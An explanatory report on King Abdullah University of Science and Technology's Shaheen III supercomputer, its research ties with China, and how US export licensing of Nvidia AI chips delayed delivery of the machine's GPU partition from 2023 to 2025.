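# KAUST's Research Ties with China and US Controls on Its AI Chips

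## KAUST, its supercomputers and US export controls on AI chips

King Abdullah University of Science and Technology (KAUST) is a state-backed graduate research university on Saudi Arabia's Red Sea coast, north of Jeddah. On 26 September 2022 Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), an American computer maker, announced that it would build the university a supercomputer, Shaheen III, with about 2,800 Nvidia processors of the kind companies use to train AI models. Eleven days later the United States announced restrictions on sales of such processors to China. Many of KAUST's students and postdocs come from China, and in 2023 the Financial Times reported that some people at the university feared its ties to China could prevent it from getting the chips. KAUST took ownership of the processors in October 2025, under a US export licence with conditions.

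### The university

King Abdullah opened KAUST on 23 September 2009 and gave it an endowment of $10 billion, according to Physics Today's *International research university opens in Saudi Arabia* (2009). *Pumping money into science*, a later article from the Swiss national research funder SNSF, puts the seed funding at $20 billion. Building costs may explain the difference, but the lower figure is probably safer because it dates from the weeks after the opening. The endowment came from government funds and now has independent managers, according to The New Atlantis' *The University the King Built*. Saudi Aramco, the state oil company, delivered the campus with the Higher Education Ministry, according to MEED's *Saudi university Kaust is an international achievement*.

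KAUST is small despite its wealth. In November 2025 it had 1,851 students, 35% of them Saudi, along with 832 researchers and postdocs and 184 faculty, according to KAUST (2025). It takes no undergraduates and doesn't offer its professors tenure. Students receive a stipend, campus housing and health insurance on admission, according to a 2025 KAUST white paper, *Advancing research, innovation, and economic growth in alignment with Vision 2030*. Students and research staff outnumber professors by more than fourteen to one and presumably run most of the jobs on the university's computers, so any limit on who may use those computers mainly affects these two groups.

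KAUST also has a part in national planning, and American officials considering a sale to it are dealing with an institution close to the centre of the Saudi state. In August 2023 Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman, who then chaired its trustees, launched a strategy that tied its research to the state's priorities in health, environment, energy and what the government calls "economies of the future". KAUST announced that the plan came with a $200 million fund to invest in technology companies. A year later KAUST (2024) launched four research centres under the strategy, including one for generative AI that is to develop models and train specialists. By late 2025 the energy minister, Prince Abdulaziz bin Salman, chaired the board. Its members included Aramco's chief executive, the minister for communications and information technology, and Tareq Amin, who runs Humain, the state-owned AI company.

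### The computers

Before Shaheen III, KAUST ran simulations on the conventional processors (CPUs) of Shaheen II, a Cray supercomputer, and AI work on the graphics processors (GPUs) of Ibex, a cluster of mixed hardware. In a talk to a supercomputing forum, the university's facilities director for research computing presented Shaheen III as a single system for both kinds of work, with a CPU partition and a GPU partition (Lee 2023, *HPC / AI Activities at KAUST & the Middle East*).

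| Machine | Main processors | Speed on the Linpack test | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shaheen II | 12,348 Intel CPUs | 5.53 petaflop/s | up to 3.5 MW |
| Ibex, GPU nodes | 248 Nvidia A100s, 266 V100s, 114 other GPUs | no figure | no figure |
| Shaheen III, CPU partition | 9,216 AMD CPUs | 35.6 petaflop/s | 5.3 MW |
| Shaheen III, GPU partition | 2,800 Nvidia GH200s | 122.8 petaflop/s | 2.0 MW |

A petaflop/s is a million billion arithmetic operations a second. Twice a year, the TOP500 list ranks the world's supercomputers by their speed on Linpack, a test in which a machine solves a very large set of linear equations. The CPU partition ranked 20th in November 2023. The GPU partition entered the list at 18th in November 2025 and had fallen to 22nd by June 2026. The GPU partition does about nine times as much Linpack arithmetic per watt as the CPU partition.

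The finished machine differs slightly from the one ordered. HPE's announcement, as carried by KAUST (2022), specified 704 GPU nodes with four Nvidia superchips each, or 2,816 in all, and promised that the whole system would be operational in 2023. The CPU partition met that date. By September 2023, Lee's slides had the GPUs due in 2024, but they missed that date too. KAUST's technical guide, *Shaheen III GPU*, describes seven installed cabinets with fifty blades each and two nodes per blade, which makes 700 nodes and 2,800 superchips. The reduction of sixteen superchips may simply reflect a tidier cabinet layout. KAUST's *Shaheen III Supercomputer* confirms the total and the speed of 122.8 petaflop/s, which exceeds the 100 that HPE had promised.

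People outside the university also use these machines. In 2023 Lee counted 157 users from 18 other Saudi organisations. In 2016 Aramco engineers used Shaheen II to simulate the movement of oil underground with a trillion computational cells. Ibex, however, is reserved for the university's own users unless an allocations committee admits an outsider, according to KAUST's *Ibex*.

### Why AI training needs GPUs

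To train a neural network, a computer multiplies large tables of numbers (the model's weights and the training data), measures the error in the result, adjusts every weight slightly to reduce it, and repeats the process millions of times. Most of the multiplications within a step do not depend on one another, so a GPU, which has thousands of simple arithmetic units, can do many of them at once. A CPU has far fewer but much more flexible cores, which suit programs with many branching decisions. A GPU for AI also has very fast memory next to its arithmetic units, which would otherwise sit idle waiting for data. The GH200, or Grace Hopper superchip, joins a 72-core CPU to one H100-class GPU with 95 gigabytes of this memory available to users.

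Linpack results understate the gap between the two partitions for AI training. The test uses 64-bit numbers, while AI training can use 16-bit numbers or shorter ones. Nvidia rates an H100 at roughly 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, about fifteen times its 64-bit rate. The AMD processors speed up much less when they use 16-bit numbers. Based on Nvidia's ratings and the hardware table in KAUST's *Compute Nodes*, the 2,800 superchips can do about 25 times as much 16-bit arithmetic as all the A100s and V100s in Ibex. Without the GPU partition, KAUST could still do AI research, but at a small fraction of the scale that the hardware it ordered would allow.

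OpenAI put the training of GPT-3, its 2020 language model, at about 3 × 10²³ operations. By a rough calculation, the whole GPU partition running at 40% of its rated speed would perform that many in a little over three days. But users are normally limited to 64 GPUs each and must justify a larger share. With 64 GPUs, the same job would take nearly five months. Shaheen III is large for a university machine but modest beside those of AI companies such as xAI, which was running 100,000 H100s at a single site in 2024.

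The CPU partition can't replace the GPUs. Training a large language model on it would be possible in principle but hopelessly slow. It can prepare training data, run statistical models and train small networks, and KAUST listed machine learning among its uses at the 2023 launch. But it is mainly used for simulations based on differential equations, such as those of climate, combustion and the flow of air around a racing car. The GPUs are also a poor substitute for the CPUs, because programs written for CPUs are unlikely to run faster on the GPUs unless someone adapts them, according to the technical guide. KAUST wanted the GPUs for projects that include Arabic language models, a simulated "digital twin" of the Arabian Peninsula, medical imaging and a robotic chemistry laboratory, according to its *Top-ranked Arab university unveils Middle East's most powerful supercomputer*.

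### How a US export control works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations. These cover goods exported from the United States and many goods produced abroad with American technology, including Nvidia's chips, which are made in Taiwan.

A seller first classifies the item using the Commerce Control List, in which BIS gives each kind of controlled good a code and a technical description. Advanced AI chips fall under code 3A090 and computers that contain them under 4A090. Classification depends on performance, so a chip that is fast enough is covered even if it has a new product name.

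Whether the seller needs a licence depends on both the code and the destination. The regulations sort countries into groups, and group D:5 contains those that the United States treats as under an arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Saudi Arabia is not in D:5, but the United States extended the licence requirement for AI chips to it in 2023. KAUST restricts its users' access to the GPUs when they travel to a D:5 country.

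The seller also checks who will receive the item and what for. The main reference is the Entity List, on which BIS names foreign companies, institutes and universities whose activities it considers contrary to US national security or foreign policy. Supplying them with the items specified in their listing requires a licence, which BIS usually refuses. Beihang University and the Harbin Institute of Technology are both on the list. The listing applies to the organisation, so it does not cover a Beihang graduate who moves to KAUST. A broader search tool, the Consolidated Screening List, combines the Entity List with other lists from the Commerce, State and Treasury departments. A match means the seller needs to look further, since some of these lists impose a near-ban and others only require extra checks.

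If the sale needs a licence and no exception applies, the exporter applies to BIS, which consults the departments of Defense, State and Energy. They consider, among other things, the risk of diversion, meaning that the item might pass from its approved buyer or use to another. BIS can grant the licence, refuse it, or grant it with conditions on where the item stays, who may use it, for what purpose, and what records the buyer keeps. These conditions still apply after delivery. The chip also remains subject to the regulations, so an owner in Saudi Arabia would need American permission to resell it to China. KAUST described its handover from HPE as "in full compliance with the export license conditions" set by BIS.

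Third countries such as Saudi Arabia drew attention because of US export controls on China. On 7 October 2022 BIS announced that it would require licences, and refuse them by default, for sales to China of chips above certain thresholds of computing and data-transfer speed, including Nvidia's A100 and H100. Chinese buyers who could no longer buy the chips directly might still get them, or get time on them, through someone else's data centre.

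### Chips, computing time and know-how

Much of the argument about KAUST depends on acts that are easy to confuse. The simplest is shipping a chip. If HPE sends a GH200 from the United States to Saudi Arabia, that is an export, and if someone then sends it to China, that is a re-export. Transferring it to another user inside Saudi Arabia can also need approval. In each case the hardware moves or changes users, and an inspector can, in principle, count it.

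Letting someone use a chip remotely is different from exporting it, because the chip stays where it is. A researcher in Shenzhen who logs in to a computer in Saudi Arabia sends instructions and gets results back. In a 2009 advisory opinion, BIS said that providing computing capacity is not in itself an export to the customer. But in May 2025 it warned that a provider may need a licence if it knows that a customer headquartered in a D:5 country will use advanced chips to train AI models for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. A licence for the hardware can also restrict its users much more tightly than the general rules do, so the wording of the conditions matters in KAUST's case.

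Under the regulations, "technology" means the information someone needs to develop, produce or, for some items, use a controlled good, such as a chip's design files or details of how to manufacture it. Showing controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States counts as an export to that person's country. BIS calls this a deemed export. A parallel rule applies abroad, so a Saudi engineer who showed a Chinese colleague at KAUST the controlled design of an American chip could be making a deemed re-export to China. Published research generally falls outside these rules.

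When a Chinese doctoral student in a KAUST office trains a model on Shaheen III, no chip goes to China and the student learns nothing about how to make one, so the shipping rules and the technology rules ordinarily do not prevent it. The student does receive computing time, and whether KAUST may provide it depends mostly on the terms of its licence.

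## KAUST's Chinese ties, the 2023 reports and the university's answers

### Chinese students, staff and research partners

KAUST advertised its ties to China before newspapers treated them as a risk. In 2023 it said that people from mainland China made up about 20% of its students, 34% of its postdocs and 9% of its faculty. It described this group as growing, but China Daily had published the same three percentages in a profile of the university around December 2022, so the figures are probably about four years old now.

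Those shares of the November 2025 headcounts would be roughly 370 students, 17 professors and at most 280 postdocs. The student number may be too high, because Saudis made up 46% of the 639 students admitted in 2025, according to KAUST (2025), compared with 35% of all students, which leaves a smaller share for other nationalities.

Chinese citizens are also the largest foreign group among KAUST's alumni, and many have taken jobs at institutions in mainland China, according to *How Saudi Arabia Bent China to Its Technoscientific Ambitions* (Al-Sudairi, Hai and Alahmad, 2023), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank. The study credits these personal links for KAUST's joint projects with the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Tsinghua University and several others. KAUST has also received Chinese state research money from the National Natural Science Foundation of China and the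 973 Program for basic research. In 2022–2023 China accounted for 28.3% of Saudi Arabia's international research collaborations in the Nature Index, which tracks papers in leading science journals, and the United States accounted for 26%. KAUST alone accounted for a significant part of the Chinese share.

### The Shenzhen agreements

In March 2023 Tony Chan, then KAUST's president, took a delegation to Shenzhen, China, and signed agreements with eight organisations, including the Southern University of Science and Technology (SUSTech), the Shenzhen Institute of Advanced Technology and the Shenzhen Research Institute of Big Data. Chan was already a member of SUSTech's International Advisory Council, and SUSTech thanked him for his advice during the visit (SUSTech, 2023). The agreements covered technology transfer, joint laboratories, staff exchanges and training for entrepreneurs. KAUST's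 announcement listed Shaheen III among the university's assets but did not offer the partners time on it.

Shenzhen's mayor, Qin Weizhong, returned the visit on 14 September with fifty delegates, who signed further memorandums on campus. KAUST presented these as part of the strategy it had launched the month before. Such memorandums often lead to little, but two other steps that day were more concrete. KAUST and the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen (CUHK-Shenzhen) agreed to select doctoral students jointly, give them an adviser at each university and award two degrees after five years. KAUST and the Shenzhen Research Institute of Big Data also opened a joint laboratory for scientific computing and machine learning, according to CUHK. The degree programme complicates any rule about who may use KAUST's computers, because its students belong to both KAUST and a Chinese university.

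Chan was not acting against the Saudi government's wishes. A state research authority co-hosted the delegation in Riyadh afterwards, with the Chinese ambassador present. Saudi Gazette (2023) listed Aramco and the Public Investment Fund, the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, among those attending.

### AceGPT

Two days after the ceremony, the partners launched AceGPT, an Arabic language model. Jinchao Xu, an American-Chinese mathematician at KAUST, had developed it with colleagues at CUHK-Shenzhen and the Shenzhen Research Institute of Big Data. *AceGPT, Localizing Large Language Models in Arabic* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) describes the work and lists twenty authors, five at KAUST and fifteen in Shenzhen. Several Shenzhen programmes, the National Natural Science Foundation of China and a KAUST research fund supported the project. Eleven KAUST graduate students helped evaluate the model's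 Arabic.

The team started from the 7-billion- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, which Meta had released for others to build on. They trained the smaller version on another 30 billion tokens, or word fragments, and the larger on another 10 billion, with Arabic making up at least 60% of the text. They then fine-tuned the model on examples that included Arabic questions from Quora, paired with answers that GPT-4 had written in Arabic. Finally, they trained a second model to predict which of two answers GPT-4 would choose, and adjusted AceGPT to produce answers that this second model scored highly.

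With GPT-4 as the judge, the larger AceGPT scored about the same as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on a set of eighty questions. Native Arabic speakers, however, preferred GPT-3.5 Turbo in 27% of comparisons and AceGPT in 16%, and called the rest ties.

AceGPT needed very little computing power. Huang and colleagues used 24 Nvidia A100s for the continued training and eight for the fine-tuning, and said limited resources were the reason they trained on so little text. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter per token, so the two versions together needed about 2 × 10²¹ operations, under 1% of GPT-3's total. Running at 40% of their rated speed, 24 A100s would need about eight days for this work, while the whole GPU partition of Shaheen III could do it in half an hour.

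The paper's account of the training doesn't give the A100s' location. They may have been in KAUST's Ibex cluster or in Shenzhen. Chinese institutions could buy A100s freely until autumn 2022. AceGPT is good evidence that KAUST worked closely with Chinese institutions on language models, but it doesn't show that the Chinese partners used KAUST's chips.

The collaboration continued after the launch. KAUST and CUHK-Shenzhen's *AceGPT v1.5 13B* credits both universities as developers of a later version. The Shenzhen Research Institute of Big Data's *AceGPT* describes plans for models of up to 70 billion parameters by the end of 2024. The largest would need more than five times as much computing per token as the 13-billion-parameter version. The institute offers the technology to Chinese companies expanding into the Middle East, so the project gave Saudi Arabia a better Arabic model and also had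 a commercial purpose for China.

### The August 2023 report

In August 2023 the Financial Times reported that Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates were buying thousands of Nvidia chips. Almost everything the newspaper reported about KAUST came from unnamed sources. The table uses the article's text as reprinted in Today in the Markets' *Saudi Arabia and UAE race to buy Nvidia chips to power*.

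| Claim about KAUST | Source given by the newspaper | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia had bought at least 3,000 H100s through KAUST | People familiar with the purchases | HPE's 2022 order specified 2,816 superchips, each with one H100-class GPU |
| 3,000 chips worth about $120 million would arrive by the end of 2023 | Two people close to KAUST's AI labs | KAUST took ownership of 2,800 superchips in October 2025 |
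| KAUST owned at least 200 A100s | People close to KAUST | Ibex has 248 |
| Shaheen III would run 700 Grace Hoppers | None | The machine has 700 GPU nodes with four superchips each |
| KAUST would build a language model similar to GPT-4 | Multiple sources close to KAUST | KAUST wanted the GPUs partly for Arabic language models |
| The lab building it had mainly Chinese researchers | None | University-wide shares only |
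| Many Chinese AI specialists came because they could not study or work in the United States after graduating from universities on the Entity List | Two KAUST sources | A later New York Times count of people from military-linked universities |

The 3,000 H100s and the 700 Grace Hoppers for the supercomputer were probably one order, though the article gives the impression of two. The supercomputer has about 700 GPU nodes, and at four chips per node that makes 2,800, which someone could round to 3,000. KAUST's list of Ibex hardware shows far fewer than 3,000 additional H100s. This is an inference, and it doesn't fit well with the words "at least", but a second purchase of that size would have been hard to hide at such a small university.

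The $120 million may not be a contract price either. The newspaper priced one H100 at $40,000, and 3,000 of them would come to exactly $120 million. A Grace Hopper superchip also includes a CPU, and HPE would have negotiated its own price with Nvidia, so the real cost of the chips could have been quite different. Data Center Dynamics' *Saudi Arabia acquires 3,000 Nvidia GPUs, UAE buys thousands* repeated both chip counts but credited the Financial Times, so it isn't independent confirmation.

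The Entity List covers only the universities themselves, so it could not have kept their graduates out of the United States. A likelier obstacle was a presidential proclamation of May 2020, which suspended visas for many Chinese graduate students and researchers with links to institutions that the US government associated with military technology. Some universities fell under both policies, which may be why the sources confused them. If the two sources were right about why Chinese researchers went to KAUST, US visa policy helped create the concentration of Chinese researchers there that later worried US officials.

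### The October 2023 report and the replies

The second article, *Saudi-China collaboration raises concerns about access to AI chips* (Kerr, Al-Atrush and Liu, 2023), appeared in the Financial Times on or about 10 October 2023, less than a month after the Shenzhen delegation's visit. It reported that people at KAUST feared the university could lose its supercomputer because of its Chinese ties. Those trying to obtain the chips thought it vital to limit cooperation with China. One person "aware of the matter" said many of those involved had taken their concerns to the leadership, adding, "They don't want to upset the US government."

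No US official makes this complaint in the article. Kerr and colleagues mention Western officials' long-standing worries about technology passing from the Gulf to China, but their evidence about KAUST comes from inside the university. It suggests what some staff expected Washington to do, but doesn't establish that Washington had threatened to withhold the chips. The United States had, however, already told Nvidia that some sales to the Middle East would need licences.

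A staff member also said KAUST worked with Chinese universities partly because they supplied cheaper interns and students for routine work such as sifting data and testing GPUs. This is one person's account, and it doesn't specify which GPUs. But it is the only claim in either article that people from Chinese universities handled KAUST's AI hardware, and it deserved more attention than it got.

KAUST described AceGPT as "an individual research project by one of our professors" and said the project had not run on Shaheen II. The description is hard to reconcile with the Chinese accounts, in which KAUST and two other institutions developed the model together. KAUST's president had also attended the opening of a joint laboratory with one of the other two. But a professor can start a project without instructions from the university, so the description may be fair about AceGPT's origin. The statement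 about Shaheen II is probably true but reveals little about how the model was trained, because Shaheen II is a CPU machine and nobody with access to A100s would have trained a language model on one. The obvious KAUST machine for the job was Ibex, which KAUST did not mention in its reported answer.

KAUST said that it had hired HPE to deliver Shaheen III, that HPE had chosen Nvidia's chips, and that the university was not buying from Nvidia directly. This account fits the public record but has little bearing on the export question, because BIS considers who the end user is, whoever the seller may be. KAUST had known which chips it was getting since at least September 2022, when HPE's announcement named them.

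KAUST defended its wider policy by pointing to its relations with many countries. It said it bought GPUs to meet the needs of its own academic community, but that community included the Chinese students and postdocs, so this answer would not have reassured anyone worried about them.

In its remaining replies, KAUST said that it complied with US export regulations, that it had a monitoring framework for Shaheen III, and that outside collaborators could not use its computers without strict controls. It limited "physical and system software access" to its own system administrator and HPE's teams. This limit helps prevent theft and tampering, but an ordinary user, who submits programs over a network, can train a model without either kind of access. KAUST's answer therefore left open which researchers would get computing time, though its later written rules address this.

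HPE replied that it was monitoring export controls and would serve its customers in line with US government guidelines. Kerr and colleagues report no direct response from KAUST to the claim that staff had warned the leadership.

### The "Seven Sons" and the American worry

In April 2024, the New York Times reported American concern about KAUST's chip order. In the version The Star reprinted as *Saudis on AI spending blitz* (2024), analysts and unnamed US officials feared that students and professors from military-linked Chinese universities would use KAUST to get around American restrictions, and might gain computing power that they could not have in China. A licence review was holding up the order, which the newspaper valued at more than $100 million. A single order of that size is consistent with the 3,000 H100s and the 700 Grace Hoppers being one purchase.

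The newspaper's review found more than a dozen KAUST students and staff from the "Seven Sons of National Defence", seven Chinese universities with close ties to the defence industry. Beihang and the Harbin Institute of Technology are among them. If KAUST had around 600 Chinese students and postdocs, a dozen would be about 2% of them. The true number could be higher, and even a small group can do a lot with a large computer. But these universities educate many people who never work on weapons, so a degree from one of them is weak evidence about what its holder does in Saudi Arabia. The newspaper did not report that any of the students or staff it found had misused KAUST's machines or passed anything to the Chinese military.

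Jürgen Schmidhuber, the German computer scientist who led KAUST's AI programme, replied that the Saudi government was ultimately aligned with the United States. He argued that American technology had built the Saudi oil industry and would be just as important for AI. He expected Shaheen III to attract researchers because no other university would have anything similar. It would also attract researchers in China, who had fewer legal ways to access such chips at home.

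### Saudi priorities and the choice between suppliers

Al-Sudairi and colleagues disagree with the common view in Washington, arguing that the Saudi state directs its cooperation with China and uses China as one of several suppliers of technology and training for its own plans. They examined twenty joint projects launched between 2007 and 2021 and found that nineteen included research and development, which they take as a sign that the kingdom wants to acquire skills as well as products. They also point out that Western institutions accounted for 61.2% of Saudi Arabia's international research collaborations, and that Saudi planners wanted 60% of the country's students abroad to be in the United States by 2030 and only 5% in China.

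They treat KAUST as an exception. They argue that Saudi and Chinese scientists generally have few personal links, and that KAUST has many because it recruited heavily in China. That recruitment served a Saudi aim, as did an Arabic language model. But their argument is about who starts the cooperation and why, so it does little to settle the American worry about who benefits from the chips. Saudi Arabia could direct a project entirely for its own purposes and still give valuable computing time to a researcher who later returns to a Chinese military laboratory. Chinese state-owned companies also carried out 60% of the twenty projects, which a suspicious export official would probably find more important than who proposed them.

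The Chinese government objected to the chip controls as a whole and filed a complaint at the World Trade Organization in December 2022. Its Commerce Ministry accused the United States of stretching the concept of national security to cover protectionism. The US government replied that trade judges should not review its security decisions. Chan, KAUST's president, made a related criticism in September 2023, the month of the mayor's visit, when he co-wrote an essay in Foreign Policy arguing that America could not stop China's rise and should give up trying. The essay was not university policy, but its timing was awkward because KAUST staff were worried about getting American permission for their chips.

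By 2024, the US was pressing Saudi Arabia more openly to choose between Chinese and American technology. US officials had told Saudi officials to pick one or the other for the kingdom's planned semiconductor industry, according to Bloomberg reporting carried in the South China Morning Post's *Saudi Arabia AI fund Alat would divest from China if US asked*. In May, the head of Alat, a state-backed technology company, said it would give up its Chinese investments if Washington asked.

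KAUST's next president, Edward Byrne, took a similar position. Byrne, an Australian neuroscientist who had led King's College London, took office on 1 September 2024, according to KAUST's *King Abdullah University of Science and Technology appoints new President*. About a month later, he signalled that the university would put American technology first and would cut its ties with China if they endangered its supply of US chips, according to the summary in GZERO Media's *A Saudi tech institute chooses the US over China*. He did not announce the end of any Chinese partnership. His position was still a marked change from Chan's talk of "Shenzhen speed" eighteen months earlier, and he took it while KAUST was waiting for the GPUs.

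## US licensing and the delivery of Shaheen III's GPUs, 2023 to 2026

The United States began requiring licences for some AI chip sales to the Middle East before newspapers wrote about KAUST's Chinese ties. Nvidia disclosed in a quarterly filing at the end of August 2023 that the government had told it to get licences for some A100 and H100 products going to certain customers and regions, including some Middle Eastern countries. Nvidia had received the notice between May and July, too early for the Financial Times articles or the Shenzhen delegation's visit to have prompted it.

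BIS can impose such a requirement by writing to a single company, without publishing a rule. Nvidia didn't name the countries or customers, and the Commerce Department said it had not blocked chip sales to the region. It is unclear from the public record whether HPE needed a licence for KAUST's superchips from that summer.

### The October 2023 rule

BIS removed the doubt on 17 October 2023, when it announced a licence requirement for dozens of countries. According to *BIS Expands Export Controls on Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*, a summary by the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the requirement covers data-centre chips with a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 or more, and some slower ones. TPP is a chip's rated speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800.

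Saudi Arabia came under the rule because it belongs to country group D:4, which the United States uses for missile technology concerns. From 17 November 2023, HPE needed a licence to send KAUST even one GH200, although KAUST had placed its order in 2022. Wilson Sonsini says the rule was meant to stop companies from countries of concern from getting chips through their foreign branches and subsidiaries.

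In its 2023 rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, the Bureau of Industry and Security adopted "a presumption of approval" for destinations outside Macau and group D:5, unless the buyer or its ultimate parent was headquartered in one of those places. This presumption covered KAUST, a Saudi state institution, which did not face the presumption of denial that applied to China.

This test depends on where the buyer is headquartered, and the nationality of a university's students is not a formal criterion. BIS reaffirmed the test in May 2026, confirming that subsidiaries of Chinese companies still need a licence for advanced chips wherever they operate, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). Even with a presumption of approval, officials assess the risk of diversion, and they could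 give KAUST's Chinese researchers as much weight as they liked in that assessment.

The presumption also does not guarantee a quick answer. The regulations give the agencies 90 days to decide an application or refer it to the President, but this excludes time spent waiting for things like further information from the applicant or assurances from a foreign government. An application can therefore stay open for a year or more without being refused.

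### Slower approvals in 2024

In May 2024, a month after the New York Times reported that a licence review was holding up KAUST's order, Bloomberg reported that US officials had slowed approvals of large AI chip sales to Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and other Gulf states while they carried out a national-security review. They wanted a common policy for the region and worried that Chinese companies would use Gulf data centres to get computing power they could not buy at home. It was unclear how big an order had to be to count as large. KAUST's order was small compared with the commercial projects Gulf governments were planning, but it was probably among the largest any Saudi buyer had placed.

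In September 2024, around the time of a conference in Riyadh, Semafor reported that Washington was considering letting Nvidia sell its most advanced chips to Saudi Arabia. An official of the Saudi data and AI authority said he expected to receive Nvidia H200s within a year. Neither the report nor his comment affected HPE's application.

BIS did make one formal change that month, opening its "validated end user" programme to data centres. An operator whose security and customers had passed an American review could then receive chips without a separate licence for each shipment. KAUST has referred to the conditions of an export licence, so its GPUs presumably did not come through this programme.

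### The AI diffusion rule and its withdrawal

In January 2025, during its last week in office, the Biden administration issued the AI diffusion rule, which extended licensing of advanced chips to most of the world and sorted countries into three tiers. Close allies could buy almost freely, arms-embargoed countries remained largely barred from buying, and Saudi Arabia was in the large middle tier. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) presented the rule as a way to streamline licensing for large and small orders.

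The rule would have partly relaxed controls on Saudi universities. A buyer in the middle tier could have received up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. KAUST's 2,800 superchips total about 44 million TPP, so HPE would still have needed a licence unless it split the delivery over two calendar years. Larger orders would have counted towards a national limit of roughly 50,000 H100-class chips through 2027. KAUST's order would have used less than 6% of that limit, which would have constrained commercial buyers far more than the university.

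None of this took practical effect. Exporters had until 15 May to comply with most of the rule (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*). On 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*). BIS said the rule burdened industry and caused diplomatic trouble with countries it had given "second-tier" status (Cassidy Levy Kent, *BIS Reverses Course on AI Diffusion Rule*).

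President Trump was in Riyadh that day, and Nvidia announced that it would sell 18,000 of its newest chips to the state-owned company Humain. The withdrawal left the written regulations unclear, because BIS had stopped enforcing a rule that it had not yet formally repealed or replaced. In practice, Saudi buyers still needed licences, and Humain waited another six months for one.

On 19 November 2025, the day after Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman visited the White House, the Commerce Department said it had authorised sales to Humain of up to the equivalent of 35,000 Nvidia GB300s, subject to security and reporting requirements. That is more than twelve times as many chips as KAUST had ordered, and each is several times as fast as an H100 for AI work. The approval came too late to help KAUST, which already had its GPUs, but it shows how much US policy had loosened since 2024, when officials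 delayed an order of 2,800 older chips.

### When the GPUs arrived

Neither BIS nor KAUST has published the dates of the application, the licence or the shipment. KAUST's technical documents narrow down the dates, and the table lists them alongside the US decisions.

| Date | US licensing | KAUST's GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Some Middle East sales need licences | KAUST expects them in 2024 |
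| October–November 2023 | All Saudi orders for advanced chips need licences | Not received |
| April–May 2024 | Approvals of large Gulf orders slow down | Licence under review |
| January–May 2025 | Diffusion rule issued, then dropped | No public delivery date |
| September 2025 (probably) | Licence already granted | HPE is installing them |
| October 2025 | Licence conditions apply | KAUST takes ownership |
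| November 2025 | Humain approved | 18th on the TOP500 list |
| June 2026 | No change for KAUST | Users have login instructions |

The New York Times described a review in progress in April 2024, so the application must date from then or earlier. The GPUs were evidently still not in service at the end of 2024. KAUST's *High-Performance Computing Systems Procedures for Terms and Conditions of Usage* (2024) covered the CPU partition and Ibex by name but not the GPU partition.

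The best evidence of when the GPUs arrived is a maintenance notice in which KAUST warned users of an outage from 23 to 26 September "during the deployment of the GPU system" and said the GPUs would not enter production that year. The notice has no year, but 2025 fits best, since KAUST took ownership the following month. Even without the notice, HPE must have had the hardware on site by about then, because seven liquid-cooled cabinets take time to install and a buyer normally accepts a supercomputer only after weeks of tests.

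BIS therefore granted the licence between April 2024 and about September 2025. The later part of that period is more likely, because KAUST's new president was still talking about the risk to its chip supply in October 2024 and HPE had little reason to leave finished hardware in a warehouse. That would put the decision around or after the change of administration, but no document confirms this.

Ordinary users got access later still. KAUST's training slides of 28 October 2025, *Shaheen III HPC 101* (2025), listed the GPUs for "Early 2026", and its public statement in November gave the same date. A getting-started leaflet, KAUST's *Shaheen III GPU Partition* (2026), has a file date of 24 June 2026. KAUST had probably admitted users some months before then, since the file date may reflect a later update, but June is the latest plausible date for the opening.

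### What caused the delay

HPE had promised the whole machine for 2023, but KAUST took ownership of the GPUs almost two years after that year ended. KAUST launched the CPU partition in 2023 and dates its regular service from February 2024. Both partitions had the same buyer, seller, building and research community, which helps to rule out some explanations for the GPU delay. The site was ready, HPE could deliver, and the presence of Chinese researchers did not prevent KAUST from getting a large American computer. But the CPUs fall outside the AI chip controls and were much easier to buy than the GPUs.

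A chip shortage probably explains why the GPUs slipped from 2023 into 2024. Nvidia announced full production of Grace Hopper only in May 2023, when demand for H100-class chips far exceeded supply. Lee gave the 2024 date on 7 September, more than a month before BIS announced the October rule. The shortage affected buyers everywhere and is a simpler explanation than Nvidia's private notice from the government, though the notice could have influenced the schedule.

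Supply is a poor explanation for the rest of the delay, because HPE was delivering the same superchips to other customers in 2024. Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico unveiled Venado, an HPE machine with 2,560 GH200s, in April 2024. The Swiss national supercomputing centre opened Alps, which has more than 10,000 GH200s, that September. Neither buyer needed an export licence. Venado is almost the same size as KAUST's GPU partition, but KAUST took ownership of its machine eighteen months after Los Alamos unveiled Venado.

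If KAUST would otherwise have received its GPUs between April and September 2024, licensing delayed delivery by roughly 13 to 18 months. This estimate is rough because HPE may have put American and Swiss customers first for reasons of its own. Licensing could also have affected HPE's priorities, since a supplier with too few chips tends to send them to buyers who can take delivery, and KAUST could lose its place in the queue while it waited for a US license. But licensing is the only known obstacle that KAUST faced and these other customers did not.

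It is harder to judge how much of the licensing delay came from KAUST's Chinese ties. The strongest evidence that they mattered is that the New York Times reported US officials' worries about KAUST's researchers while the application was pending. Byrne's promise to put American technology first also suggests that the university's leaders took the risk seriously. But officials may have had these worries without holding up the licence because of them, and none has publicly said that the ties caused the delay.

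KAUST would probably have waited for its GPUs even if it had never recruited in China, because Washington slowed large chip sales to the whole region in 2024, including to buyers with no comparable Chinese student body. A comparison with Humain is inconclusive. KAUST got its GPUs before Humain got approval for its large purchase, so KAUST's ties to China did not put it behind every other buyer. But Humain was founded only in May 2025 and waited about six months, under an administration keen to sell chips to the Gulf.

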